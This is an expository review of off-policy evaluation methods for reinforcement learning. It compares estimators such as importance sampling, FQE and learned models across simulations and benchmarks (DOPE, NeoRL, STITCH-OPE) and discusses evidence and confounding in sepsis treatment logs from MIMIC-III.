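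A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* varies the horizon while keeping both policies fixed. It is loosely modelled on a programme in which counsellors visit the families of young children with behavioural problems. Each family has a functioning score from 0 to 4. At every step, the policy decides whether to add a home visit, which raises the chance of improvement from 15 to 45 per cent and lowers the chance of decline from 30 to 15 per cent. The behaviour policy adds a visit with probability 0.6 if the score is 0, and 0.1 less for each further point. The target policy adds one with probability 0.9 if the score is 0 or 1, and 0.1 otherwise. The target policy is therefore never more than 1.8 times as likely as the behaviour policy to choose a given action.

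The exact variance of an episode's weight grows from 2.8 at 4 steps to 256 at 16 steps and 5.8 billion at 64. The variance of the visit ratio grows only from 0.13 at 4 steps to 6.28 at 64. The true variance of the weights can't be lower at 64 steps than at 32, but the survey's estimate from 100,000 simulated episodes was, because the episodes with the largest weights were too rare to appear.

The table shows the error of seven estimators over 500 repetitions. The errors for 16-step episodes are in units of reward, and those for 64-step episodes are fractions of the true value, so only the ranking of the estimators can be compared between columns.

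| Estimator | Error, 2,000 episodes of 16 steps | Relative error, 500 episodes of 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Visit ratios | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Doubly robust | 0.37 | 1.24 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.60 | 2.06 |
| Ordinary importance sampling | 1.56 | 2.85 |

At 64 steps, the learned model is typically off by about 3 per cent and ordinary importance sampling by 285 per cent. The doubly robust estimator is more accurate than weighted importance sampling on the 16-step log, but on the 64-step log its error is more than four times that of weighted importance sampling. The doubly robust estimator's corrections use unnormalised weights, which can be very large over 64 steps, while weighted importance sampling normalises its weights.

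The task suits the learned model unusually well because there are only ten combinations of score and action. Longer episodes provide more data about the same few probabilities. For example, 500 episodes of 64 steps contain 32,000 transitions.

With a deterministic target policy, weighted importance sampling may give no estimate. In another of the survey's examples, about when to replace an engine, the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by coin toss. With ten decisions per episode, the weighted estimate was undefined for 21 of 40 simulated logs, because no episode in those logs matched the target policy's choice at every decision.

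Direct methods can also fail when episodes are very long. In the 1,000-step Enduro game, Voloshin and colleagues found that no direct method convincingly beat the average logged return, which estimates the value of the behaviour policy and ignores the target policy.

Episode length may not be the only reason for the failure in Enduro, where the methods also had to learn from screen images. Voloshin and colleagues point out that the field had no natural benchmark with complex observations and short episodes. They blame the failure on long episodes and sparse rewards, but they also list Enduro's rewards as dense. Images alone don't make direct methods useless. In a version of Mountain Car that also used images, with 250 steps and a fairly large policy mismatch, FQE and the visit-ratio method of Liu, Tang and colleagues tended to do best among the direct methods.

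### More episodes from the same policy

If an estimator's error is mostly sampling noise, four times as many episodes should halve the error. In the home-visiting simulation, going from 500 to 2,000 episodes of 16 steps roughly halved the error, from 0.21 to 0.11 for the learned model, from 0.76 to 0.37 for the doubly robust estimator and from 1.14 to 0.60 for per-decision importance sampling. At that rate, per-decision importance sampling would need around 15,000 episodes to match the learned model's accuracy with 500.

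A larger log reduces an estimator's error much less when that error is mostly bias than when it is mostly noise. Kallus and Uehara, in *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), tested a near-policy case in Windy GridWorld, a small navigation task. The target policy acted at random 10 per cent of the time and the behaviour policy 20 per cent. Increasing the size of the evaluation log from 250 to 750 reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.09 for the doubly robust estimator and from 0.64 to 0.39 for step-by-step importance sampling. Both reductions are close to the factor of 1.7 expected if all the error were noise. The direct method's error fell only from 2.9 to 2.6.

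In Windy GridWorld, the direct method's error with the smaller dataset was 17 times that of the doubly robust estimator. Although the policies were similar, the direct method evidently had an error that more evaluation data couldn't remove. It was the more accurate of the two in the home-visiting simulation, where it had a separate entry for every score and action and so could represent the truth exactly.

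*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also tests the estimators with incorrect fitted values. With 500 episodes of 16 steps, the direct method's error doubled to 0.41, nearly all of it bias. The doubly robust estimator also used incorrect values and had almost no bias, but its error was 0.78, so the direct method was still more accurate. If noise keeps halving with each fourfold increase in data, both errors should be about 0.39 at 2,000 episodes, and the doubly robust estimator should be more accurate with more data than that.

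Across their environments, Voloshin and colleagues found that direct methods tended to beat hybrids and importance sampling when the policies differed a lot and the log was small, but the hybrids caught up as the log grew. In a deterministic gridworld with 25-step episodes, the error of the best direct methods rose with the mismatch and fell with the number of episodes. FQE and the visit-ratio method did best with little data, but $Q^\pi(\lambda)$, a relative of FQE that uses several future steps in each update, did better with more data.

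More episodes also can't make up for wrong behaviour probabilities. When the survey's simulation used incorrect probabilities, the error of per-decision importance sampling rose from 1.14 to 86.7 because the mistakes multiply over 16 steps. The doubly robust estimator's error rose from 0.76 to 6.4 even though its fitted values were right. It was still close to unbiased, so double robustness can keep bias low without making individual estimates accurate.

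### More data from other policies

In all these comparisons, the extra episodes came from the same behaviour policy. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of adding data from a different policy. They trained a policy on each of six simulated control tasks and used the final version as the target. Every log contained one million transitions from the target. They then added up to two million transitions from a random policy, or one million from one of four weaker policies, without removing any target data.

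The features come from the last hidden layer of the network that learned to estimate values during training, and they should be able to represent the target's values well. The table gives the error of least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) on two tasks with simulated walking and hopping robots.

| Random transitions added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 13.88 |
| 0.5 million | 9.38 | 32.73 |
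| 1 million | 13.18 | 45.61 |
| 2 million | 16.86 | 67.78 |

The tested states had average values of about 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d. Relative to these averages, the error rose from less than 1 per cent to about 5 per cent in Hopper, and from about 4 to 20 per cent in Walker2d.

FQE's error also generally grew with the amount of random data added. Theory predicts that FQE can amplify errors from round to round when the logged data differs from what the target policy would encounter. This can't explain the growth in LSTD's error, because LSTD solves for the final weights directly, without rounds, so the solution itself must have got worse. A likely reason is that, with two million random transitions added, two-thirds of the data being fitted comes from behaviour that may be irrelevant to the target policy.

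Wang and colleagues used the true values to choose the best regularisation strength for each method. Analysts in practice don't have these values, so they would probably do worse. In Walker2d, the choice of regularisation strength strongly affected FQE once the log contained random data.

They also tested whether FQE was accurate enough to tell the target apart from a weaker policy. For each of the four weaker policies in each task, they added its data to the log and compared FQE's error for the target with the true difference in value between the two policies. The error was smaller than the difference in only 5 of 24 cases, and four of those were in HalfCheetah, where the differences were very large. The error was above 1,000 in nine cases, including one in CartPole, where typical values are about 90.

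The failures did not consistently get worse as the added policy got weaker. In CartPole, the error was above 1,000 with data from the second-best of the four policies but only 15 with data from the worst. A policy's score is therefore a poor guide to whether its data will make FQE fail. The test is also somewhat harsh because it uses errors at individual starting states, some of which could cancel in the average that determines a policy's value. Two of the supposedly weaker Hopper policies were slightly better than the target, so FQE could not have passed in those cases, whatever its error.

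The logs still contained enough information for a good estimate. Wang and colleagues concede that importance sampling with the correct weights would have worked, because at least 30 per cent of the trajectories came from the target policy. Let $p_\pi(\tau)$ be the probability that the target policy produces episode $\tau$, let $p_o(\tau)$ be the same probability for the other policy, and let $\alpha$ be the target's share of the episodes. The correct weight is then

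$$\rho(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{\alpha\,p_\pi(\tau) + (1-\alpha)\,p_o(\tau)} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.3$, no weight can exceed 3.4, however long the episode. The expected squared weight has the same limit, so the effective sample size is at least about 30 per cent of the log, which is as many episodes as the target policy generated. An analyst who knew which episodes came from the target policy could do almost as well by averaging only their returns.

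To compute this weight, the analyst must know both policies and their shares of the log. Multiplying step-by-step ratios for a single averaged behaviour policy would not give the same protection. Wang and colleagues regard the 30 per cent share as unrealistically high, and in most pure offline datasets the share is zero. Their experiment shows that FQE and LSTD can fail even when a good estimate could be computed from the log.

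### Very small logs and knowledge from other tasks

Yu, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, instead handle small logs with InCOPE, a neural network trained on thousands of artificial evaluation problems for which they can calculate the target policy's exact value. For a new problem, the network receives a summary of the log, the target policy and basic facts such as the horizon, and estimates the policy's value without further training. They tested it on simulated navigation (GridWorld), cancer treatment (Tumor), a ride service (Dispatch) and intensive care (Clinical), each with at most a few dozen states.

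To vary the mismatch, they generated eight candidate behaviour policies for each problem and chose the one furthest from the target. In each state, they took half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, then averaged this over the states the target would visit. The behaviour policy then moved towards the chosen candidate $q$ in five steps:

$$\pi_b = (1-\alpha)\,\pi + \alpha\,q, \qquad \alpha \in \{0,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 0.75,\ 1\}$$

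At $\alpha = 0$, the target policy generates the log. Each step moves the logging policy another quarter of the full distance away from the target. The environment, target policy and number of episodes stay the same.

This mixture is demanding because it combines the policies at every step. At $\alpha = 0.5$, each action ratio can be as high as 2, so the weight of a 24-step episode can reach about 17 million. If half the episodes came entirely from the target policy, as in a mixture like Wang and colleagues', no weight could exceed 2.

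Yu and colleagues found that in GridWorld and Tumor, InCOPE's lead over six existing methods became clearer as the policies diverged. When the policies were furthest apart, InCOPE had the lowest average error in all four domains. At that distance, they also varied the number of episodes, from 4 to 24 in GridWorld and Dispatch, 8 to 48 in Tumor and 24 to 160 in Clinical. InCOPE led at every size in GridWorld, Tumor and Clinical. In Dispatch, it led with 4 episodes, but a model learned from the log almost matched it by 24.

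To measure how much of this accuracy comes from the log, Yu and colleagues retrained the network without any information from it, leaving only the target policy and the basic facts about the task. The table compares the average absolute errors with those of the best existing method and of a constant guess equal to the average value across the training problems. The figures come from separate sets of test problems from the same generators, so small differences between rows mean little.

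| Method | GridWorld | Tumor | Dispatch | Clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the six existing methods | 0.953 | 1.229 | 0.566 | 0.199 |
| Constant guess | 1.093 | 3.757 | 1.897 | 0.109 |
| InCOPE without the log | 0.812 | 1.134 | 1.054 | 0.093 |
| InCOPE with the log | 0.785 | 0.680 | 0.323 | 0.072 |

In GridWorld, removing the log raised the error only from 0.785 to 0.812, less than the variation between training runs. The network's estimate there comes almost entirely from the target policy, the task description and what it learned from other problems. In Dispatch, removing the log more than tripled the error, so the network was using it.

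The GridWorld result also affects how to interpret the mismatch test. A poor log has little effect on an estimate that barely depends on it. As the behaviour policy moves away from the target, the existing methods lose accuracy, while InCOPE can still rely on its training. Its growing lead therefore does not show that it is better at extracting information from mismatched data.

The fallback works only if the training problems resemble the new one. When Yu and colleagues replaced the rewards in the training problems with random ones, the GridWorld error rose from 0.764 to 1.679, and the Tumor error from 0.660 to 3.829. Both errors are larger than those of the constant guess in the table. A hospital that trained such a network on simulated patients could not easily tell whether the simulation was close enough.

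The existing methods also faced very hard conditions. The version of FQE in this study keeps a separate table for each step and assigns zero to any state-action pair missing from the log. Dispatch has 96 state-action pairs, so a log of 8 episodes leaves at least 88 of them empty at every step. FQE's average error in Dispatch was 13.2, about seven times that of the constant guess. A learned model that pooled the data from all steps had an error of 1.4. FQE's high error here is therefore better evidence of how this version handles missing data than of how FQE would perform with a function that generalises between states.

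### Effects that agree across the studies

The most consistent finding is that greater policy mismatch raises the error when log size and episode length are fixed. Voloshin and colleagues found this for every class of method they tested. InCOPE in GridWorld is a partial exception, but only because it hardly uses the log.

More episodes from the same behaviour policy generally help too, though they help less when more of the error is bias. Quadrupling the home-visiting log roughly halved the error of three different estimators, while tripling the Windy GridWorld log improved the direct method by only 10 per cent.

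The effect of longer episodes depends much more on the estimator. Methods that multiply action-probability ratios quickly get worse as episodes lengthen. A learned model can remain accurate over 64 steps if the environment is simple and the logged data covers it, but in Enduro, direct methods were barely better than a plain average.

The effect of data from other policies also depends on the estimator. Adding two million random transitions made LSTD's error nearly eight times as large in Hopper and five times as large in Walker2d, although correct importance weights would have kept the extra data from doing much harm. The total number of transitions is therefore a poor measure of how useful a mixed log will be.

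None of these studies separately varied mismatch and dataset size in a complex task whose log contained no episodes from the target policy, which is the situation most analysts with a pure offline dataset face. The home-visiting simulation and InCOPE's test problems have few states, and Wang and colleagues' datasets for more complex tasks always included a million transitions from the target policy.

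## Benchmarks that rank many policies

Most of the experiments so far compared an estimate with one policy's true value. A team with dozens of candidate policies from different training runs mainly needs to rank them, and the ranking can be right even if every estimate is far off.

Suppose a hospital has three dosing programs, under which 70, 74 and 79 per cent of patients would survive. Its charts leave out patients who died after moving to another hospital, which raises every estimate by 12 points, to 82, 86 and 91. The ranking is still perfect. In general, each estimate is the true value plus an error $b$ that all candidates share and an error $e_i$ of its own, and the shared part cancels:

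$$\hat V_i - \hat V_j = (V_i - V_j) + (e_i - e_j)$$

If 80 per cent of patients survive under the doctors' current choices, all three programs are worse than the doctors, even though their estimates make them look better. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore notes that a team may still need an absolute estimate to judge the cost and danger of deployment.

When two candidate policies act alike in most states, more of the error in their estimates cancels in the comparison, because both estimates depend on the same logged transitions and a lucky run of outcomes there raises both. If the policies depart from the logged behavior in different states, their errors come from different gaps in the data and may not cancel.

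*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reports results for five versions of one language-model agent. Their true success rates were between 6.5 and 16.5 per cent, and every estimate was 30 to 37 percentage points too high. The estimates still ranked the versions correctly except for swapping two neighbours, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. Two versions of another agent never succeeded, but their estimated success rates were about 54 per cent.

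### The two halves of DOPE

Fu and colleagues built the Deep Off-Policy Evaluation benchmark (DOPE) to test ranking and selection as well as value estimates. Each task has between 10 and 96 candidate policies. Its three metrics are absolute error, rank correlation and regret@k. To compare results across tasks, the researchers rescale policy values so that the worst candidate has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1. A regret@1 of 0.3 means that the candidate with the highest estimate falls short of the best one by 30 per cent of the gap between the worst and best candidates.

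The benchmark has two halves, each named after the existing collection of logs it uses. In the RL Unplugged half, Fu and colleagues trained the candidate policies on the same log that the estimators later used to evaluate them. They ran four offline learning algorithms with various settings and three random seeds, and saved snapshots during training. In the D4RL half, most candidates are snapshots from separate online training, in which the policy collected its own data. The halves also differ in many other ways.

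| | RL Unplugged half | D4RL half |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Nine from the DeepMind Control Suite | Simulated running and walking robots, mazes, a robot hand |
| Source of the logs | Training runs of several agents, including failures | Random, half-trained and expert policies, human demonstrations, a route planner |
| Transitions per log | 40,000 to 3 million | 5,000 to 4 million |
| Candidates per task | Up to 96 | Usually 11 |
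| Sparse rewards | None listed | Robot-hand tasks and some mazes |

The route planner further complicates the maze logs because its actions depend on which waypoints it has reached, not only on the current state.

### Which methods led

Fu and colleagues report an overall rank correlation of 0.69 for the RL Unplugged half and 0.25 for the D4RL half, but they do not say how they combined the methods and tasks to get these numbers. Their detailed results are more informative and give each method's median across tasks. The D4RL results cover 25 logs and leave out the learned models and distributional FQE.

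| Method | Median rank correlation, RL Unplugged | Median rank correlation, D4RL |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model, autoregressive | 0.90 | – |
| FQE | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Distributional FQE | 0.69 | – |
| Learned model, feed-forward | 0.64 | – |
| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Variational power method | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| DICE | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Importance sampling | −0.17 | 0.23 |

The autoregressive model predicts the parts of the next state one after another, while the feed-forward model predicts them all at once. DICE and the variational power method both estimate visit ratios.

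In the RL Unplugged half, learned models and FQE clearly beat importance sampling and the visit-ratio methods on all three scores. The autoregressive model also had the lowest median absolute error. In the D4RL half, FQE had the best absolute error and regret@1, but importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator ranked the candidate policies slightly better than FQE did.

The drop from 0.69 to 0.25 therefore doesn't apply to every method. FQE dropped by about 0.5 and the doubly robust estimator by about 0.3, but importance sampling did better on the supposedly harder half. Importance sampling's results also varied a lot between tasks. On Humanoid Run, which is in the easier half, its rank correlation was 0.91, compared with −0.02 for ordinary FQE.

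Learned models and FQE also failed in different ways. On tasks where the autoregressive model did worse than distributional FQE, it gave all the candidates similar values. On tasks where distributional FQE did worse, it greatly overestimated poor policies. Overestimating poor policies is more dangerous for someone who plans to deploy the candidate with the highest estimate.

Individual D4RL results are very noisy because there are few candidate policies. If an estimator ranked 11 policies at random, its rank correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.32, compared with 0.10 for 96 policies. A rank correlation of 0.3 on a single D4RL log is therefore weak evidence that an estimator ranks policies better than chance.

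The D4RL half allows one cleaner comparison, because several logs share the same task and candidates. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, importance sampling had a regret@1 of 0.05 with the log from a half-trained policy and 0.73 when the log also included expert episodes. With the same change, FQE's regret@1 fell from 0.38 to 0.14. Fu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliably robust to a change of log, though differences between single logs are uncertain.

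### Why the halves are not near-policy and pure offline

Fu and colleagues remark that, in their experience, all methods work better when the behaviour policy is a noisy or perturbed version of the target, the case that Chen and colleagues later named near-policy. The remark was part of their explanation for why the visit-ratio methods did so badly in the easier half of the benchmark. Neither half contains logs made by adding noise to a candidate, so the two halves don't correspond to near-policy and pure offline data.

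A near-policy dataset is logged by a variation on an existing target policy. In the RL Unplugged half, the candidate policies were instead learned from an existing log. That log is pure offline by origin, because it was made without reference to any candidate. But the candidates learned from its actions, and some simply imitate them, so they are less likely to reach situations the log doesn't cover.

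Such a candidate can still be far from the behaviour policy. If a log contains mostly clumsy episodes, the best action in some state might make up only 2 per cent of the choices, while a good learning algorithm might pick it every time. The action ratio is then 50, and a few such states are enough to ruin importance sampling. FQE may still work well, because 2 per cent of a large log can be thousands of examples. This would explain why FQE and learned models did well in the RL Unplugged half while importance sampling did badly, since the candidates' actions appear in the log but much less often than the candidates would choose them.

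The D4RL half is closer to the usual meaning of pure offline, because most of the candidates neither generated the log nor were trained on it. Still, a log from a half-trained policy may resemble the behavior of some candidates, which range from nearly random to expert. The two halves also differ in tasks, rewards and data sources, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.25 does not isolate the effect of distance from the target.

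Using the same log for training and evaluation can also make candidates look better than they are. If an action was followed by high rewards by chance, the learning algorithm may adopt it for that reason, and an estimator using the same log will then overvalue the action too. An independent log would not contain the same chance rewards.

### NeoRL and conservative logs

Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) built the *NeoRL* benchmark around the data they expect from a working factory or trading system. Operators there rarely experiment, so the logs are small and repetitive. The tasks include controlling three simulated robots, solving an industrial control problem, trading stocks and managing energy storage in buildings.

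To make the logs, the researchers trained a policy on each task and saved versions that earned about 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the expert's return. At each level they chose four policies with similar returns. Three produced the training log, and the fourth produced a separate test log a tenth of the size. In most tasks the researchers added noise to 20 per cent of the actions. The training logs have 99, 999 or 9,999 episodes, except for stock trading, which has only the two smaller sizes.

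Validation matters in these conditions because offline training often produces a policy no better than simple imitation of the log. Qin and colleagues compared six learning methods with imitation on 51 datasets. In half of the 306 comparisons, the trained policy did no better, even though the researchers had used the simulator to choose the best settings.

They then tested whether FQE could choose between policies without the simulator. They used nine Walker2d logs, one for each combination of three quality levels and three sizes. For each log, the candidates were hundreds of policy snapshots from all the learning methods. The main results cover snapshots from the second half of training, when policies are more stable. The table averages the published figures over the three quality levels, on a scale where 0 is the worst candidate's return and 1 is the best candidate's.

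| Episodes in the log | Rank correlation | Return of FQE's top choice | Average return of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | −0.18 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| 999 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 9,999 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The average rank correlation over all nine logs was −0.005, so FQE's ranking was no better than chance. The policy it ranked first was worse than the average candidate on every log. Even the best of its five highest-ranked policies was below average on six of the nine logs.

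More episodes improved the ranking but not the top choice. The two scores can diverge because a single overestimated policy hardly affects a rank correlation. Suppose an estimator ranks 200 policies perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. The rank correlation is still 0.97, but anyone who deploys the top choice gets the worst policy.

Some of the Walker2d candidates were easy for an estimator to misjudge. One learning method trained policies inside a learned model of the environment without constraining them to stay near the logged data. Even its best policies scored well below the behaviour policy, and some scored below a random one. Such policies probably reach states that the log doesn't contain, where FQE has to extrapolate. Qin and colleagues also averaged the fitted values over states sampled from the log, which can favour a different policy than averaging over starting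 states would.

The candidates in NeoRL learned from the logs, as did those in the RL Unplugged half of DOPE, where ordinary FQE had a rank correlation of 0.94 on Walker Walk. Training on the log is evidently not enough to make candidates easy to rank. A plausible reason for the difference is that the RL Unplugged logs include failures and successes from whole training runs, while each NeoRL log comes from three policies of similar skill. However, the simulators, candidates and versions of FQE also differ, and Qin and colleagues tested only one estimator on one robot. In the NeurIPS version of *NeoRL*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) still found that existing evaluation methods could hardly select the best policy.

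### Scores from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent improvement on the D4RL tasks comes from *STITCH-OPE* (Goli, Gimelfarb and colleagues, 2025), which trains a diffusion model on segments of logged episodes, usually 8 time steps long for these tasks. A diffusion model is a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data by gradually removing the noise. To evaluate a target policy, the model generates one segment, starts the next from the state where that one ended, and continues until it has a whole episode. A second network predicts the rewards.

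Without guidance, the model would generate episodes like those in the log. At each denoising step, the method therefore pushes the segment towards actions the target policy prefers and, less strongly, away from actions the behaviour policy prefers. Generated episodes tend to stay too close to the logged behaviour without the second push. Short segments help because the model can join parts of different logged episodes and makes fewer separate predictions than one that predicts each time step individually.

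Goli and colleagues tested the method on logs from half-trained policies for three D4RL robots. For each robot, they used ten of DOPE's candidate policies and episodes of 768 steps. They also reran older methods. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| STITCH-OPE | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| One-step learned model | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
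| Visit ratios | −0.09 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| Importance sampling | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Whole-episode diffusion | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.50 |
| Doubly robust | 0.69 | 0.50 | −0.48 |
| FQE | 0.17 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

STITCH-OPE averages 0.75 over the three robots, and the next best method, the one-step model, averages 0.50. STITCH-OPE's main advantage is consistency, since several older methods do well on one robot and badly on another.

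The method's value estimates are less consistent. Goli and colleagues report the logarithm of the error. If this is the natural logarithm, the typical error was about 10 per cent of the range between the worst and best candidates for Hopper, 26 per cent for Walker2d and 43 per cent for HalfCheetah. The method ranked candidates best on HalfCheetah, where its value estimates were least accurate. Whole-episode diffusion had about half the error on HalfCheetah but ranked the candidates much worse.

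Ranking accuracy still depends on the choice of log. On Hopper, STITCH-OPE's rank correlation was 0.83 with a mixture of half-trained and expert episodes, but 0.51 with expert episodes alone. An expert log contains few of the mistakes that weak candidate policies make, so it gives little information about how harmful those mistakes are. The error in the estimated values was no larger on the expert log than on the half-trained policy's log, which is further evidence that value error and rank correlation are only loosely related.

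Longer episodes also remain a problem. When Goli and colleagues lengthened Hopper episodes from 128 steps to 1,000, STITCH-OPE's error rose from about 1 to 20 per cent of a fixed range, and FQE's from about 11 to 50 per cent. Part of the increase comes from longer episodes having larger returns. STITCH-OPE was the most accurate method at every length they tried.

The method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities, which many historical logs lack. Goli and colleagues also used settings they had found helpful on these tasks, but an analyst without true values could not choose settings that way.

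According to *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025), the state of the art on DOPE is Energy-based Transition Models, a 2024 method that also learns how the environment behaves.

Much of the rise from DOPE's original 0.25 to STITCH-OPE's 0.75 may come from different implementations, episode lengths and candidates, plus the noise in ranking so few policies. The older methods also scored much higher in the new experiments. On the same Hopper log, the doubly robust estimator had a rank correlation of −0.31 in DOPE and 0.69 in the rerun, and FQE went from −0.29 to 0.17. The three logs are also a small part of the D4RL half and exclude its mazes and robot hand, so the new results don't show that the gap between the halves has closed.

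Goli and colleagues did not test STITCH-OPE on the RL Unplugged half, where the best method in 2021 already had a median rank correlation of 0.90. Ranking has improved on some of the harder logs, but these results do not show whether the gap between the two halves has narrowed.

There is less sign of progress in FQE's value estimates. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) covers all 220 combinations of four D4RL robots, five logs and 11 target policies. For each combination, it uses several selection rules to choose among 60 versions of FQE. The average error was 58 to 60 per cent of the range of policy values under every rule, and using 16 times as much data for the selection made almost no difference. If the true values were spread evenly over that range, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of about 27 per cent.

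## Evidence from hospital, commercial and robot logs

Researchers can check an estimate of a policy's performance by running the policy, but outside a simulator that means trying it on patients, customers or machines. None of the sepsis studies below tested its policy on patients. Online businesses run live tests routinely, but mostly of small changes to systems that already work. Robot laboratories can test even bad policies, because a failure such as a dropped cup does little harm.

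### Sepsis: a few dozen patients carry the estimate

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Researchers who want a computer to choose the doses mostly use MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. These records are a pure offline dataset.

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues took the records of 19,275 patients from this database and divided their stays into four-hour steps. A stay had up to 20 steps and 13 on average. At each step, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of doses. The only reward came at the end, +100 if the patient survived and −100 otherwise. The researchers trained a policy on 80 per cent of the patients and evaluated it on the other 3,855, repeating this with 50 random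 splits.

The learned policy was deterministic, so a patient's weight fell to zero the first time the doctors departed from the policy. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had nonzero weight. Their stays were unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps, because a short stay gives doctors fewer chances to depart from the policy. Even the deterministic policy closest to actual practice, which always takes the doctors' most common action, matched only 167 patients, whose stays averaged 6 steps.

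The resulting estimates were poor. Unnormalised importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A learned model estimated the policy's value at about 70, compared with about 30 for the doctors. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a stay of 13 steps, saving every patient would give a value of only about 51, so an estimate of 70 means the model predicted no deaths and much shorter stays.

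Normalised per-decision weighting gave plausible numbers but made a policy of never treating anyone look best. The estimate for that policy gives weight only to untreated patients, and doctors tend to leave less ill patients untreated. The weighted doubly robust estimator favoured the learned policy, but its estimates include some of the learned model's overestimation, and the policy's possible advantage disappeared without the model.

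Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, used 18,377 stays of up to 80 hours from the same database and held out 15 per cent for the final test. Survival earned 100 points and the evaluation applied no discounting, so a policy's value is its estimated survival rate. To keep more patients in the estimate, they mixed each learned policy with 10 per cent of the estimated clinician policy. They also capped the weights.

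The table shows one family of their policies, each trained and tested with the same step length. The clinicians' survival rate was 94.1 per cent.

| Step length | Most steps in a stay | Effective sample size | Survival, weighted importance sampling (95% interval) | Survival, FQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 48 | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 94.4 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 81 | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) | 95.4 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 162 | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 95.3 |
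| 8 hours | 10 | 306 | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 96.7 |

Every row covers the same patients and hours of treatment. Cutting the hours into shorter steps gives the policy more chances to disagree with the clinicians, and the effective sample size falls from 306 to 48. All four intervals for importance sampling include the clinicians' own rate. The two estimators rank the policies in almost opposite orders, although the differences are small and policies with different step lengths aren't strictly comparable. FQE's published intervals don't help to resolve this, because the one for one-hour steps runs from 94.7 to 94.9 and doesn't contain the estimate of 94.4.

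In Sun and Tang's search for a good policy, the candidates with the smallest effective sample sizes had estimated survival rates close to 100 per cent, and the estimates fell as the effective sample size rose. Picking the highest estimate would have meant picking a policy with hardly any evidence behind it. Sun and Tang therefore set minimum effective sample sizes, which they had to choose by hand. The policies that met these minimums still chose doses quite differently from the clinicians, which Sun and Tang acknowledge may limit the policies' clinical use.

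Two newer sepsis studies, like the earlier ones, include no results from treating patients with the learned policy. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a doubly robust value estimate 0.214 above the clinicians' on held-out MIMIC-III patients, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.091 to 0.300, and FQE gave a consistent result. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) calls online evaluation impossible because its researchers do not test on live patients, so it reports measures of policy quality, safety and agreement with clinicians. Agreement with clinicians shows only how close the policy is to past practice.

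### Reasons that never reach the chart

Adding patients or evaluating a policy closer to the doctors' own would fix the small effective sample sizes, but not the problem of doctors acting on information missing from the chart.

Suppose that, among patients with identical charts, half look grey. A grey patient has a 40 per cent risk of death and the others have a 10 per cent risk. A high dose of a drug lowers either risk by 5 percentage points. Doctors give it to 90 per cent of the grey patients and 10 per cent of the others. Because the high dose goes mostly to the sicker patients, it appears harmful in the log, where 32 per cent of the patients who got it die, compared with 13 per cent of the rest.

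A policy that uses only the chart and gives the high dose to 40 per cent of patients instead of 50 would be a near-policy case, with an effective sample size of 96 per cent of the log. Reweighting predicts that the death rate would fall from 22.5 to 20.6 per cent, but it would actually rise to 23 per cent because fewer patients would get a helpful drug.

Moving the policy closer still, to 49 per cent, shrinks both the error and the real difference between the policies. The estimate is an improvement of 0.19 points when the truth is a deterioration of 0.05, so the sign is still wrong. Closeness helps an analyst who only wants the policy's approximate death rate, but it may not help one who wants to know whether the policy beats the doctors. A larger log would make the estimate look more certain without correcting its sign.

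In intensive care, such errors can arise when doctors expect a patient to die, because they may withdraw aggressive treatment and provide comfort care. If the state doesn't include that decision, the data show low doses followed by death but not the reason. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) calls this a "palliative confounder" and finds that a standard measure of prediction error doesn't detect the harmful behaviour that models learn from it.

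Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can show that the log contains every such factor. Clinicians have to judge that from their knowledge of the disease. The analyst can also discard a factor that the chart recorded. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 clusters and repeated this from different random starting points, the resulting policies recommended the same treatment as the original only 26 per cent of the time. At least some of those groupings must have lost information that mattered for treatment.

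### Recommendations and advertisements

If a computer chooses actions at random from known probabilities, and records those probabilities along with the information it used, no unrecorded factor influences its choices. The log therefore avoids the problem of the grey patients. Many online systems work this way, and their episodes often last a single step. A company running such a system can also run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or the new system and compares the results.

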